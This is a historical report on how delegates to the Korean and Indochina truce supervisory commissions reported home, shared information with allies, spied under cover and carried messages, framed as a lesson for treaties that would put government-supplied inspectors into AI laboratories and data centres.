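# Supervisory commission delegations as intelligence channels: Korea, Vietnam and the inspection of AI facilities

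## What were the supervisory commissions in Korea and Indochina, and to whom did their members answer?

Two international commissions supervised the truces that halted the Korean War in 1953 and France's war in Indochina in 1954. In Korea, officers and diplomats from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia served on the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC), which checked whether either side was building up its forces. In Vietnam, the International Commission for Supervision and Control (ICSC) did similar work, with India as chair and Canada and Poland as the other members. Related commissions worked in Laos and Cambodia. The ICSC's Canadian members went home in January 1973. The NNSC withdrew its inspectors from the ports in 1956 but still exists, with Swedish and Swiss officers at Panmunjom, the village on the Korean truce line.

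The commissions' members all worked for their own governments while they served. They sent reports to their capitals, and some shared what they learned with allies. A few were intelligence officers, and a few carried messages between governments at war. Any treaty that let foreign inspectors into AI laboratories and data centres would raise the same difficulty if governments supplied the inspectors.

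### What the commissions had to watch

The Korean armistice of 27 July 1953 let the opposing armies stay in Korea but capped their strength. Under paragraph 13 (United States Forces Korea, *The Korean War Armistice Agreement*, 1953), each side could rotate up to 35,000 soldiers a month, man for man, and could replace lost or worn-out aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition "piece-for-piece". These soldiers and equipment had to pass through ten ports of entry, five on each side, from Pusan on the south coast to Sinuiju on the Chinese border. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC) kept an inspection team at each port and had mobile teams ready to go where one side alleged a violation. It reported its findings to the Military Armistice Commission (MAC), which was made up of officers from the two opposing commands.

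The Vietnam agreement of July 1954 followed much of this pattern. The *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* ("The World and Japan" Database, 1954) sets a ceiling of 15,500 soldiers a quarter for each party and lists fourteen points of entry, seven on either side of the line that split the country. The ICSC had a wider brief than the NNSC, as it also supervised the regrouping of the two armies, the release of prisoners and the right of civilians to move to the other zone. *The Role of the International Commission for Supervision and Control in Vietnam* (Słowiak, 2019) reports that, by the ICSC's own count, 892,876 people left the North. The Geneva Conference (1954) also planned general elections for July 1956 under the supervision of the same member states. South Vietnam postponed them, and they never took place.

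The two bodies differed in how they reached decisions and in the legal standing of their staff:

| | NNSC, Korea | ICSC, Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | None | India |
| Fixed inspection teams | 10 | 14 |
| Mobile teams | 10 at first, in reserve | Number left open |
| Make-up of a team | At least four officers, half from each side's nominees | Equal numbers from the three states |
| Decisions | Equal numbers from each side's nominees must be present; no casting vote | Majority, with the chair decisive in a split; unanimity on violations that might restart the war |
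| Destination of reports | The MAC | The two parties; the Geneva Conference states if a party refused or obstructed |
| Status of staff | Diplomatic privileges and immunities | "Full protection" and assistance from both commands |

The NNSC in Korea had two members from each camp and no casting vote, so it could deadlock over any contested inspection. In Vietnam the Indian vote settled most questions, so the Canadians and the Poles both sought India's support. Before the first joint conference, the Polish government instructed its delegate not to antagonise the Indians.

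### Who proposed the members

Paragraph 37 of the Korean armistice defined neutral nations narrowly, as "nations whose combatant forces have not participated in the hostilities". Alliances did not matter, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified, as did Switzerland.

The American-led UN Command had sought access to all parts of Korea and at one point proposed joint teams from the two armies, according to the UN Security Council's *Special Report of the Unified Command on the Armistice in Korea* (1953). The Chinese and North Koreans refused. On 3 December 1951 they offered inspection by neutral countries at agreed ports, as Zala, Steiner and Bär (2023) recount from Swiss diplomatic papers in *Die Schweiz und die NNSC*. General Ridgway, the UN commander, reported in a telegram that year that the other side had mentioned Czechoslovakia and Poland and would accept Switzerland, Sweden and Denmark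 (*Commander in Chief, Far East (Ridgway) to the Joint Chiefs of Staff*). The UN Command then nominated Sweden, Switzerland and Norway, and the communist side nominated Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The United States refused to accept the Soviet Union as a neutral. In spring 1952 the two sides agreed to drop Norway and the Soviet Union, which left each side with two nominees.

In August 1952 the Swiss foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, told his cabinet colleagues that on the Korean commission Switzerland would be a neutral on behalf of one belligerent. Switzerland agreed to join anyway, partly because a refusal might have endangered the truce.

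Słowiak traces the final membership of the Vietnam commission to a Chinese proposal, and the British Foreign Office suspected that the Indian diplomat Krishna Menon was behind it. According to Legion Magazine's *The peacemakers*, a Canadian account of the mission, Belgium was the first choice for the Western seat until the Chinese and Vietnamese objected to a former colonial power. Canada took the seat without enthusiasm. Poland was acting on an order from Moscow and began preparing on 20 July 1954, before the results of the conference were public.

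### How a delegation worked

Under both agreements the opposing sides split the commissions' running costs equally, but each member government chose and instructed its own delegates. The Swiss federal cabinet decided to take part, and the army recruited the officers and worked out their pay, equipment and insurance. The head of the delegation, Friedrich Rihner, wrote directly to Petitpierre from Tokyo on the day of the armistice. Poland's ambassadors to the ICSC took instructions in Warsaw and consulted officials in Moscow and Beijing on the way to their posts. Słowiak finds no sign that they were controlled remotely after that. Warsaw trusted them to know how to support the communist side.

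Delegations could also keep their own communications. Under the Korean armistice, the host commanders had to provide drivers, interpreters, signals staff and equipment, but the NNSC could use people from its member states instead. In Vietnam, the teams were entitled to any modern means of communication they required. Of the first 150 Canadians there, 135 came from the armed forces, and the army's contribution included clerks and signallers. India supplied most of the ICSC's logistics.

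The NNSC delegations used this freedom very differently. Prague planned to send 384 men, according to Hays and Polišenská (2018) in *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace*, a volume of conference papers based partly on Czech archives. The Chinese insisted on cutting 84 men, and Prague gave the surplus equipment to its delegation on the separate commission for prisoners of war. A photograph in Cold War Korea's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*, a Charles University summary, shows Czechoslovak officers presenting vehicles and communications equipment to North Korea as gifts. Those gifts may not have come from the delegation's own stock, but the surplus equipment suggests that the contingent arrived largely equipped.

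The Swiss delegation had an authorized strength of 96 to cover headquarters, ten ports and the mobile teams. That left few people to run its own transport and communications, which the armistice required the UN Command to supply. The delegation spent its first four weeks in an American camp, and both the Swiss and the Swedes could call on UN helicopters.

The communist delegations were not independent of their hosts either. Their link with home ran almost entirely through North Korea, and nobody would promise them a helicopter in a medical emergency. In the South, Polish inspectors travelled on American military aircraft. Still, the difference in the delegations' sizes matters for intelligence, because a delegation of 300 has room for people whose real work is not inspection. A delegation with its own signallers can also send messages home over a channel the host does not run.

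Czechoslovak and Polish delegates to the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC) in Korea sometimes took direction from Chinese officers as well as from their own capitals. Tomáš Smetánka, a former Czech ambassador to Seoul, found records of about fifty secret meetings between these delegates and Chinese and North Korean officers from September 1953 to June 1954. He estimates that about a hundred took place in the first year, or roughly two a week. A Chinese officer usually opened by setting out the line to take at the next NNSC session.

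In October 1953, for example, the American member of the MAC wanted the airfield at Uiju in North Korea inspected. The Chinese officer told the delegates to argue against the inspection and to delay the team's departure. A week later the Czechoslovak delegate complained that his hosts had wasted the time gained, because they had had more than 46 hours in which they could have emptied the airfield of everything except bombed-out planes. These delegates formally answered to the NNSC and to their governments, but in that first year they took their daily instructions from the Chinese command, which was one of the parties under inspection.

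### Reporting, sharing, spying and carrying messages

Accusations against the commissions often run together four activities that differ in law and in the harm they could do.

*Reporting home* means the ordinary diplomatic reports a delegation sends to its own government. Czechoslovak diplomats in the NNSC wrote regularly to Prague about South Korea's foreign policy, armed forces, politics and economy. Czechoslovakia and South Korea had no diplomatic relations, and the historian Prokop Tomek, in the volume edited by Hays and Polišenská, calls the delegation a kind of substitute mission.

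Neither founding agreement has a rule on members' reports to their own governments. Paragraph 40(a) of the Korean armistice comes closest to a ban, since it makes inspection teams report to, and take direction from, the NNSC "only". Read strictly, that would stop a Swiss major at Pusan from writing to Bern. But he could talk at any time to the head of his delegation, whom the paragraph does not cover and who could write to Bern himself. Paragraph 13(j) suggests that such reports were allowed, since it grants NNSC staff the privileges of "accredited diplomatic personnel", who routinely report home. Under the Vietnam agreement, teams report their findings to the ICSC, but the text does not include the word "only".

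*Sharing with allies* means passing those reports, or information gathered on request, to a friendly government. The best-known case is Canada's promise to keep Washington informed about Vietnam. Ottawa had already asked the State Department for background material because it knew so little about Indochina. Neither agreement mentions sharing, so a government that could lawfully receive a report broke no term by passing it on, although the host might well have felt deceived.

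*Espionage under cover* is secret collection by intelligence officers who hold posts in a delegation, as Polish officers did in Korea. Neither agreement forbids it by name. The Korean negotiators set one limit on what inspectors could look at in paragraph 42(c), which withholds authority for "inspections or examinations of any secret designs" of weapons. The immunities in paragraph 13(j) would have shielded a spy from prosecution, leaving expulsion as the host's main remedy. The Vietnam agreement contains neither the immunity nor the protection for secret designs. Its Article 35 entitled mobile teams to the documents and witnesses that their task required.

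In the *messenger role*, a commissioner carries confidential messages between governments at war, outside the commission's mandate. Blair Seaborn, a Canadian member of the ICSC, did this between Washington and Hanoi. In Korea, the Czechoslovak and Polish delegations tried to arrange unofficial contacts in 1968, after North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo*. The Korean armistice made the MAC the intermediary between the opposing commanders but left the commanders free to use "any other means". Paragraph 50 also allowed any member of the NNSC to communicate with any member of the MAC, so a commissioner had lawful access to both sides. The Vietnam agreement neither gives the ICSC a messenger role nor rules one out.

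The hardest distinction to draw is between reporting home and espionage, because officials call both "intelligence". Virdee (2009), in *The Untold Story*, a thesis on the Canadian foreign ministry, quotes Seaborn, who later coordinated intelligence in Ottawa and whose definition of foreign intelligence includes both open and covert sources. Canada had no foreign spy service like the CIA, and Virdee treats the ministry as its collector of information from human sources. By Seaborn's definition, nearly every cable from Saigon was intelligence. Tomek's account of a 1974 Czechoslovak directive is similarly ambiguous. He writes that it gave the NNSC delegation an "intelligence function", which may mean agents and secret payments or only careful reading of the Seoul newspapers. How a person obtained the information and which service employed him are more useful tests than the subject of his report,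 since diplomats and spies both write about armies.

### What the evidence is worth

Internal papers from the time are the most trustworthy sources, especially minutes and cables whose writers did not expect an opponent to read them. The Czechoslovak delegates, for example, had no reason to claim falsely in secret minutes that they obeyed Chinese officers. Such papers are most reliable on what their writers said, wanted and did. Ridgway's telegram is good evidence of the offer made in the talks but poor evidence of the motive behind it. The available record is also incomplete. Smetánka found records of about half the meetings he believes took place, and Zala and colleagues print seventy of the some 250 documents on the NNSC in their database.

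Intelligence files need more care. A service's papers about its own officers can settle who employed them, but its reports about foreigners often rest on a single informant's word. In the CIA's *Members of the Polish Truce Commission to Korea*, an unnamed source claims that Polish officers already on duty in North Korea would join the truce commission, and guesses that some of them should speak Korean. The form marks the appraisal of content as "tentative". The report is a reason to search the Polish archives for those officers, but it proves little on its own. A delegate's later career can also mislead. Ladislav Bittman served in the Czechoslovak delegation to the prisoners' commission and later became a successful spy, but that does not show that he was one in Korea.

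Memoirs and interviews rank lower as evidence than dated cables. Mieczysław Maneli, who headed the Polish delegation in Vietnam, published his recollections after emigrating, and Virdee interviewed retired Canadian officials in 2003, decades after the events. Such accounts may be the only source for a private conversation. But people tend to remember their own diplomacy as important, so a dated cable should take precedence where the two conflict.

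Press and political accusations are the weakest evidence of what inspectors did. A speaker in a United Nations debate recalled that in November 1954 South Korea's provost-marshal general had warned the Czechoslovak and Polish members to leave within a week. This account is decent evidence that he made the threat, but not that the members were spying.

Public statements can mislead historians, as an air crash a year later shows. On 7 November 1955 an American military plane crashed north of Kunsan, killing its pilot and three Polish inspectors. According to Przystanek Historia, a Polish history website, the Chinese and North Koreans suggested alleging sabotage, while the Polish mission used the deaths to accuse the UN Command of neglecting the inspectors' safety. The UN Command blamed the weather, but its internal documents record that the 22-year-old pilot had too little experience of such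 flights and had ignored the forecast, and that the plane carried no radio navigation system.

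## Were inspectors spying in South Korea, as Seoul said?

Some of the Polish inspectors were spying. The South Korean government made a much broader accusation in August 1955, that both the Polish and the Czechoslovak members of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC) were stealing military secrets under the control of disguised Soviet officers. Polish archives contain good evidence that Polish intelligence officers served at the South Korean ports and collected information on American forces. There is much less evidence for the rest of the accusation. The spying only partly explains why the inspectors left the ports in June 1956, because inspection in North Korea had never worked properly and both Seoul and Washington had other reasons to want the teams gone.

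### The ultimatum of August 1955

Attacks on the inspectors had begun more than a year earlier. On 31 March 1954 demonstrators in Pusan fired pistols at Czechoslovak representatives. The next day a crowd at Kunsan threw stones at the Polish inspectors' barracks, and grenades went off nearby during the night. In *PRL na straży pokoju w Korei*, an essay for Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, the historian Marek Hańderek describes both incidents as part of a wave of protests that was strongest in the towns with inspection teams.

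In August 1955 the government gave all five teams until midnight on the 13th to leave South Korea. Mass demonstrations started on 7 August at Inchon, Pusan, Taegu, Kunsan and Kangnung, the five southern ports of entry. *Disturbances in Korea* (1955), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, describes thousands of wounded veterans camping near the inspectors' billets. At Inchon, demonstrators blocked the 1,000-yard causeway to Wolmi Island, where the team lived, so the American army sent in supplies by boat. At Pusan, a crowd tried to break down the barbed-wire fence around the billet, and some Koreans were injured. The South Korean police blamed American bayonets, while a US Eighth Army spokesman called the wounds "self-inflicted".

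South Korea's Office of Public Information accused the Czech and Polish inspectors of spying. According to The Press' *Appeal by Rhee* (1955), its statement said that Moscow had placed high-ranking officers on the commission to direct the Czechs and Poles, and that the Czechs and Poles had used their position to learn the military secrets of South Korea and the United Nations forces. The government also accused them of illegal photography and propaganda. The article gives no names, dates or documents to support the charges. On 10 August President Syngman Rhee asked his supporters to demonstrate without violence.

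Rhee's government seems to have had considerable influence over the crowds. Its spokesman asked the United States to withdraw its soldiers from the inspectors' compounds and promised that the inspectors would then meet no violence. Few governments could promise that if the protests were spontaneous. The size of the demonstrations is therefore poor evidence of how many South Koreans believed the spying charge or cared about it.

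All four of the commission's member states, including Sweden and Switzerland, rejected the ultimatum to leave, as The Press reported in *South Korean Ultimatum* (1955). Major-General Harlan Parks, the senior delegate of the UN Command, promised the teams a military guard if necessary. When the communist side complained that the demonstrations gravely violated the armistice, he answered that the Command had no control over the opinions of Korean civilians. Inspection continued after the deadline. Almost three months later, according to Przystanek Historia, the three Polish officers who died in the November air crash were still working at the port of Kunsan.

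### Polish military intelligence at the ports

Polish military intelligence, the Second Directorate of the General Staff, placed officers in the Polish delegation to the NNSC. Those who reached the southern ports gathered information there. Hańderek writes that they were mainly interested in where American troops in South Korea were stationed and how they were armed.

The ports gave them a close view of American forces, which Polish intelligence had badly lacked during the war. Hańderek (2024), in *Pozyskiwanie danych wywiadowczych o wojskach zachodnich przez oficerów attachatu wojskowego komunistycznej Polski*, a study of Poland's wartime military attachés, describes the work of Lieutenant-Colonel Włodzimierz Sasim. He went to Beijing and North Korea in 1951 with a list of 33 questions about the British and American armies, 29 of them about the Americans. He depended mostly on his hosts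 for answers. They gave him about 400 kilograms of captured equipment, including bazookas, mines, radios and machine guns, and once took him to the port of Namp'o, where he could look through binoculars at American positions more than ten kilometres away. That summer the North Koreans refused to let Polish officers work at their General Staff or travel near the front. Sasim died in September 1951 after an American fighter fired on his car.

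Two years later, Polish officers were living in South Korean ports with a treaty right to watch American soldiers and weapons come ashore. Hańderek cites Sławomir Cenckiewicz, an earlier historian of the Second Directorate, who thought that it could do almost nothing in the West in the early 1950s because communist embassies were under surveillance and local communist movements were no longer useful. Cenckiewicz named the Korean War and the NNSC as exceptions.

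During the war, Warsaw ordered Sasim to gather information on equipment that had not seen service in the Second World War, such as the American Patton tank, the British Centurion tank and the 89-millimetre bazooka. It also asked about American jet fighter tactics, the napalm bomb and how landings from the sea were carried out. Sasim sent his material from Beijing to Warsaw in the diplomatic mail. The Directorate's specialists judged it valuable, used it and sent back more precise questions. The officers in the NNSC worked for the same Directorate and probably had similar orders, but the study of the attachés ends with the war and does not cover them.

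The inspectors could easily get their findings out of South Korea. The three officers who died in November 1955 were flying from Kunsan to Seoul on an American military plane, on their way to the commission's headquarters near Panmunjom. A Polish officer could therefore carry out notes he had written at the port on the host's transport, with the immunities that the armistice gave inspectors. The Polish delegation's link home ran from Panmunjom through North Korea.

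The number of spies among these inspectors is harder to establish. Poland sent more than a thousand people to the Korean mission over the whole Cold War, most of them soldiers, and Hańderek counts nearly a hundred who worked in military intelligence. That total does not show how many of them served before 1956. The first two contingents had 301 and 300 members, together more than half of everyone Poland sent if the total was only a little over a thousand. If a tenth of each contingent worked for military intelligence, the first two had about thirty such officers each. But from the 1960s Poland kept fewer than ten people in Korea at a time, and a small mission of career officers may well have contained a higher proportion of spies. In that case, the early contingents had fewer than thirty each.

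Far fewer men would have been enough to watch the ports. If the other four southern ports had as many Polish officers as Kunsan had in November 1955, about fifteen men could cover every place where American troops and weapons lawfully entered the country.

The inspectors could also learn a lot without doing anything secret. Time's *The Mess in Korea*, published while John Foster Dulles was Secretary of State, says that the Poles and Czechs gathered much useful information by "legal, above-board snooping" around docks and airfields, apart from any real spying. An inspector who had to check that a new tank replaced an old one of the same type could not avoid learning the type. He could report it to the commission and then, separately, to the Second Directorate. But his work at the port did not include finding out where the tank went next, and the location of American units was one of the two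 main subjects on which the Polish officers collected information.

The Second Directorate's officers were therefore spying under cover, even on days when they wrote down only what the armistice entitled them to see. The Americans at the ports could not tell an intelligence officer's notes from an honest inspector's. They also could not reduce the risk by hiding the weapons, because the inspectors were there to count them.

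Most of the Polish officers probably learned more by looking than by talking. The commission worked in English, and Hańderek describes ignorance of foreign languages, especially English, as one of the delegation's basic problems for years. Even the later, smaller contingents often had only one person who knew English. Captain Stanisław Kuczera reported in 1961 that every member of the Swedish and Swiss missions spoke at least one or two foreign languages, and some spoke three.

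The basic finding rests on the service's own papers and is sound, but the account depends heavily on one historian, Hańderek. He noted in 2024 that nobody had yet examined how Polish military intelligence used the NNSC as cover. His own article on the subject, which draws on Polish and American documents, appeared in 2025.

A defector provides some independent support. Władysław Tykociński, a Polish diplomat who also worked for intelligence, asked the Americans for asylum in 1965 and testified the next year before the US House Committee on Un-American Activities. Hańderek recounts in *North Korea Revelations from the Polish Archives* that Tykociński recalled some of the service's activities in Korea. Polish intelligence also placed officers, including Tykociński, in the separate commission for prisoners of war. If Warsaw used both Korean commissions in this way, the spying at the ports was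 probably policy rather than the initiative of a few officers.

### The Czechoslovaks and the "disguised Russian officers"

Hańderek studied Polish officers, and the two delegations' voting together is not enough reason to apply his findings to the Czechoslovaks. The Czechoslovaks' secret meetings with Chinese officers and regular reports to Prague show that they were not neutral, but not that any Czechoslovak intelligence officer was at Pusan or Inchon. The directive on the delegation's "intelligence function" dates from 1974, eighteen years after the teams left the ports, so it is weak evidence about 1955. Personnel files on individual officers, like those Hańderek used for Poland, would be much better evidence.

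Seoul's charge that disguised Soviet officers were in Korea was wrong, or at least unproven, but it had some basis. During the Korean War, officers of the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, headed both the Polish Second Directorate and its most important sections. In its early years, Polish military intelligence also worked on the principle that it served the whole "anti-imperialist camp" and not only Poland. If the GRU officers kept their posts in Warsaw after the truce, they could have set the tasks of Polish spies in Korea from there.

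Moscow may also have gained more from the inspectors than from the wartime attachés. In his study of the attachés, Hańderek doubts that they obtained anything the Soviet services did not already have. Soviet advisers were in North Korea for almost the whole war, and Soviet intelligence officers helped interrogate American prisoners. His doubt applies less to the period after July 1953, when Polish inspectors could enter South Korean ports but Soviet officers had no open way in, because the United States had refused to accept the Soviet Union on the commission. His study of the wartime attachés cannot show whether the inspectors' reports reached the GRU.

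The Chinese officers who instructed the Polish and Czechoslovak delegates in the first year were steering the commission's business. The Chinese command could have controlled the delegates' votes while Warsaw, perhaps with Soviet officers in charge, directed any spying.

### The Swiss and the Swedes

South Korea did not make the same accusation against the commission's Swedish and Swiss delegations. General Choy Duk Shin, who commanded the South Korean First Army Corps, said in August 1955 that their representatives were "all right" and called the others communist sympathisers. His opinion shows which delegations Seoul considered friendly, but it is no evidence either way on whether Swiss and Swedish officers passed information to the Americans.

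The Swiss certainly had the opportunity to pass intelligence to the Americans. They depended on the UN Command for transport, and they also worked at northern ports that the Americans could not visit. If a Swiss major had described a North Korean airfield to an American colonel over dinner, probably nobody else would have known.

Much of this information could reach the Americans lawfully. The NNSC's reports went to American officers on the Military Armistice Commission, so an inspector who wanted the Americans to know about a suspicious shipment could try to have it included in an official report. The Poles and Czechoslovaks could obstruct this, which would have given a frustrated Swiss or Swedish officer a motive to share the information privately. The best evidence of private sharing would be cables from the heads of the Swiss and Swedish delegations and American notes of conversations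 with their officers. The natural place to look for Swiss evidence is the full diplomatic database on the NNSC, not only the published selection.

Polish intelligence took an interest in Swiss and Swedish colleagues as possible sources. Young Polish officers serving in Korea regularly met American, Swedish and Swiss officers and diplomats. They studied selected individuals and picked out candidates whom the service might recruit later, in easier conditions. In isolated cases they used members of other delegations in Korea itself. Hańderek cites Colonel Jerzy Mrówczyński, the mission's analyst in the late 1970s, who treated his Swiss counterpart as an "operational contact". That was Mrówczyński's view of the relationship, and the Swiss officer may have believed he was simply talking with a colleague.

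Two decades earlier, Severyn Bialer had told the US Senate of something similar but cruder. Bialer, a former propagandist for the Polish communist party who had defected in January 1956, testified that June that Polish members of the truce mission used money, vodka and compromising information to recruit agents in other delegations. He said they collected anything discreditable about their colleagues and sent it to Warsaw for future use. According to The Press's *Truce Team in Korea* (1956), Bialer said his information came from sources of the highest rank, among them a General Morsky, who headed the Polish team.

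Morsky was Albert Morski, who led the Polish mission at the time of the Kunsan air crash. But Bialer was repeating what others had told him, to a committee that wanted to hear about communist subversion. His claim about collecting material for later use fits well with what Hańderek found in the archives. His claim about paid agents inside other delegations needs separate evidence, because it goes further than the Mrówczyński case, which also came about twenty years later.

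### The interpreter who stayed behind

Early in September 1953, about a month after the commission began its work, an English interpreter in the Polish delegation defected to the Americans. Jan Hajdukiewicz, a 28-year-old from Łódź, was due to fly back to the Polish camp with another officer after an inspection in the South. According to Time, a small plane was waiting at dawn for its Polish, Czech and Swiss passengers when Hajdukiewicz ran to an American major, Edward Moran, and told him that he was afraid to return to communism.

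Hajdukiewicz had decided during the journey to Korea that he would flee, according to Hańderek. The American officer could not grant asylum but promised to arrange it, and he drove Hajdukiewicz to his superiors. The heads of the Polish mission accused the Americans of kidnapping their interpreter and demanded his release. The accusation stood for one day, until the Americans held a press conference in Seoul at which Hajdukiewicz explained why he had fled. They soon took him to Okinawa and then to the United States.

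Warsaw had taken a risk with Hajdukiewicz because it needed English speakers. He did not belong to the party or to any institution that demanded ideological commitment, and he had joined the delegation only for his language skills. After his escape, the mission examined its other interpreters more closely and removed several. It recalled one woman for being too quick to enter sexual relationships. The removals presumably worsened the shortage of English speakers and made it harder for the delegation to inspect and to spy.

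The defection does not prove that the mission was spying. In Hańderek's account, Hajdukiewicz's explanation in Seoul was about his own decision to leave. But the defection does show that the UN Command could also learn from the inspectors, since an interpreter hears much of what his delegation's officers discuss. Anything he told the Americans about the delegation's methods and people would have been useful intelligence.

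### Inspection in the North

While Polish officers watched American deliveries in the South, the Swiss and Swedes had great trouble seeing anything in the North. Colonel Paul Wakker, who led the Swiss mission for part of 1953 and 1954, described the procedure in a report that Hańderek summarises. Inspectors had to give two hours' notice before checking a railway station, and they usually found no military material when they arrived. On the rare occasions when the Swiss and Swedes saw suspicious packages and asked to examine them, the Poles and Czechs blocked the request. They argued that if the stationmaster had declared that the packages contained no military equipment, it must be true.

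Two hours was enough time for a train to leave a station, so inspectors who found a station empty could neither establish a violation nor rule one out. Because the commission could deadlock, the Poles and Czechoslovaks could prevent a decision by continuing to disagree, without persuading their colleagues.

Wakker belonged to a delegation that the UN Command had nominated, and he had reason to blame the other side for the commission's failure. But there is good evidence from communist files too. The secret minutes on the Uiju airfield fit his account, and Hańderek concludes from Polish records that the Poles helped North Korea to avoid surprise inspections. In 1987 the head of the Polish mission still had instructions to work closely with the North Korean military staff at Kaesong and to help draft proposals that favoured North Korea as much as the other members would accept.

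The obstruction allowed North Korea to deploy new equipment fairly quickly, including Soviet MiG fighters, and Hańderek argues that this encouraged the South to rearm as well. *Korea*, a newsreel script about the end of the commission's work, reports that the UN side put the number of aircraft brought into the North at between four and five hundred. That figure came from one of the two opposing commands and may be too high. But there is no serious doubt that modern aircraft arrived in the North and that the inspectors at the northern ports failed to prevent it.

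### Did spying end the inspections?

Hańderek calls the Polish spying a "good pretext" for the South Korean government's attacks on the commission. In the more detailed *The activities of Polish military intelligence*, Hańderek (2025) gives the spying a larger role. He argues that it had a "meaningful impact" on the political and military situation in Korea between 1953 and 1956, and that South Korea and the United States both used the issue to curb the commission's functions. The two statements are compatible, because a pretext can have real political effects, and a government that wants to remove inspectors for other reasons is better off with a true accusation than a false one.

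Seoul had other reasons to want the inspectors gone. Rhee had wanted to continue the war until the communist side was completely defeated, and he opposed an armistice that in practice confirmed the division of Korea. South Korea did not sign it and had no representative on the Military Armistice Commission. So his government already objected to the truce before the inspectors arrived to supervise it. General Choy linked unification to the inspectors' removal in August 1955, when he said that he expected the free nations of the world to help unify the country and that South Korea was determined to be rid of the supervisory commission.

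Seoul also demanded more than the spying charge required, because its ultimatum was an attempt to end inspection altogether. Seoul told all five teams to leave, including the Swiss and Swedes, although it accused only the Poles and Czechoslovaks. South Korea might have replied that the teams could not work without Poles and Czechoslovaks, because the armistice required equal numbers from each side's nominees. But a government concerned mainly about spies could have asked for particular officers to be replaced.

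The US position changed between August 1955 and the following spring. In August the US-led UN Command protected the teams and told the communist side that it would guarantee their safety. On 5 May 1956, according to *Korean Truce Supervision*, a news report from Washington, the United States told its Korean War allies that they should soon take steps to abolish the commission. By then only three inspection teams remained on each side, and the commission's functions had shrunk sharply over two years. The Americans may have wanted the teams gone well before May, since they had long complained about the commission. But in August 1955 they would not let South Korean crowds remove it by force, despite the spying charge.

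The change seems to have had a lot to do with weapons. North Korea was evading the piece-for-piece rule on new arms, while the UN Command in the South had inspectors from the other bloc at its docks. *U.S. Efforts to Secure the Withdrawal of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission*, a chapter in the U.S. State Department's published diplomatic papers, covers the NNSC's withdrawal together with the introduction of advanced weapons into Korea. The department's historians chose that pairing, and it does not prove that one policy caused the other. Still, a government considering more modern weapons for Korea had an obvious interest in not having inspectors there to record their arrival.

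American diplomatic preparations included a secret circular telegram of June 1956, listed in the same chapter, to some twenty diplomatic posts. The posts included Bern and Stockholm, the capitals of the two neutral members that the UN Command had nominated, but not Warsaw or Prague. *U.N. Decision in Korea* (The Press, 1956) reports that by 6 June the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* was already condemning the American command's one-sided action as an "arbitrary violation" of the armistice. This complicates Hańderek's statement that South Korea forced the inspectors out, because the UN Command made the decision that *Pravda* attacked, although Seoul had pressed for their removal longer and harder than anyone. Bialer testified publicly about Polish recruiting on 11 June, after the decision, so his testimony cannot have caused it, but American officials could have heard the same story from him in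 private during the spring.

The teams left the southern ports that month, and North Korea soon closed its own ports to them. They would probably have had to leave even if no Polish officer had been a spy, because North Korea would still have rearmed out of the inspectors' sight, Rhee would still have opposed the truce, and the Americans would still have been bound by limits that the other side ignored. It is easier to imagine the inspections surviving the spying than the obstruction. If Swiss and Swedish officers had been able to inspect northern airfields and trains without warning, the United States would have gained something valuable in exchange for accepting Polish inspectors at Pusan, and it might have tolerated some espionage to keep it.

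The best argument for giving the spying more weight is that newer weapons would have been much more valuable to the Second Directorate than the equipment Polish officers saw being replaced in 1953. Most of that equipment had seen action in the war, and some of it had already fallen into communist hands. An intelligence officer on the dock would have become a bigger risk just as Washington was considering whether to send newer weapons. The spying could therefore have strengthened the American wish to close the ports without being the original reason for it. American documents that compare the damage from Polish spying with the disadvantages of the arms limits would be the most direct test of how much the spying mattered.

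Both sides certainly used the commission's troubles for propaganda in these months. In December 1955 the Polish mission announced it would claim compensation from the United States for the three officers who had died near Kunsan. The Americans ignored the claim while the commission's future was in dispute. They paid each family $10,000 in November 1959, when the inspection teams no longer existed and the money had lost most of its political meaning.

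After 1956 the NNSC could work only in the demilitarised zone, a strip four kilometres wide, and could not check what happened outside it. Polish military intelligence could no longer observe the southern ports but kept officers in the delegation, partly because Korea was a useful training post where they could meet Western officers. Hańderek reports that when General Roman Misztal, the head of Polish military intelligence, visited Pyongyang in mid-1989, the North Koreans asked that Polish members of the NNSC and other Poles able to enter South Korea carry out intelligence operations there on North Korea's behalf. Misztal advised his superiors to agree. Poland's democratic reforms had already begun, and what came of his advice is unknown because the later intelligence files are still classified.

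## What did the Canadian delegation in Vietnam pass to Washington and London?

Canada's delegation in Vietnam told its allies what happened inside the International Commission for Supervision and Control (ICSC), what conditions were like in the communist North, and what its officers saw of troops, weapons and, later, bomb damage. Ottawa offered to share this information with the Americans before it agreed to join the commission. Canada had no foreign spy service that could place officers in its delegation, as Poland's did in Korea, and Virdee reports no case of a Canadian delegate stealing documents or paying agents. But by 1961 a Canadian intelligence bureau was listing what it wanted to know about Vietnam, and in March 1962 officials had a memorandum on the delegation's "intelligence gathering activities". Five years later the government denied that its delegates were spying. The denial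 was defensible under a narrow definition of spying, but it left out the sharing of information with allies.

### The offer of July 1954

The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, invited Canada to join the three Indochina commissions in July 1954. Brendan Kelly calls the invitation "unexpected, unwelcome, but unavoidable" in his introduction to Lansdowne, Etheridge and Calvert's *Supervising a Peace That Never Was*, a volume of Canadian diplomats' recollections. Canada had only 267 foreign service officers in 1954 and already had troops committed in Korea and Western Europe. According to Virdee, the Canadian government was also greatly worried about how the United States would react if it accepted.

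On 23 July the Canadian ambassador in Washington, Arnold Heeney, told Robert Murphy, a senior American diplomat, that Canada would pass on what its delegation learned. According to the State Department's record of the meeting, Murphy replied that such a "private arrangement" would work to the advantage of both countries. Heeney also said that his government hoped the Americans would see a benefit in Canadian participation, and that it expected criticism from all sides for its performance in Indochina. The cabinet had not yet made its final decision, which Heeney expected on 24 or 26 July. Canada accepted on 27 July.

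Ottawa made the first offer. James Eayrs, the Canadian historian whose 1983 book *Indochina: Roots of Complicity* is Virdee's main source on the subject, thought Canada made it to win more American support for its membership. In return, the Americans offered Ottawa reports from their own diplomatic posts.

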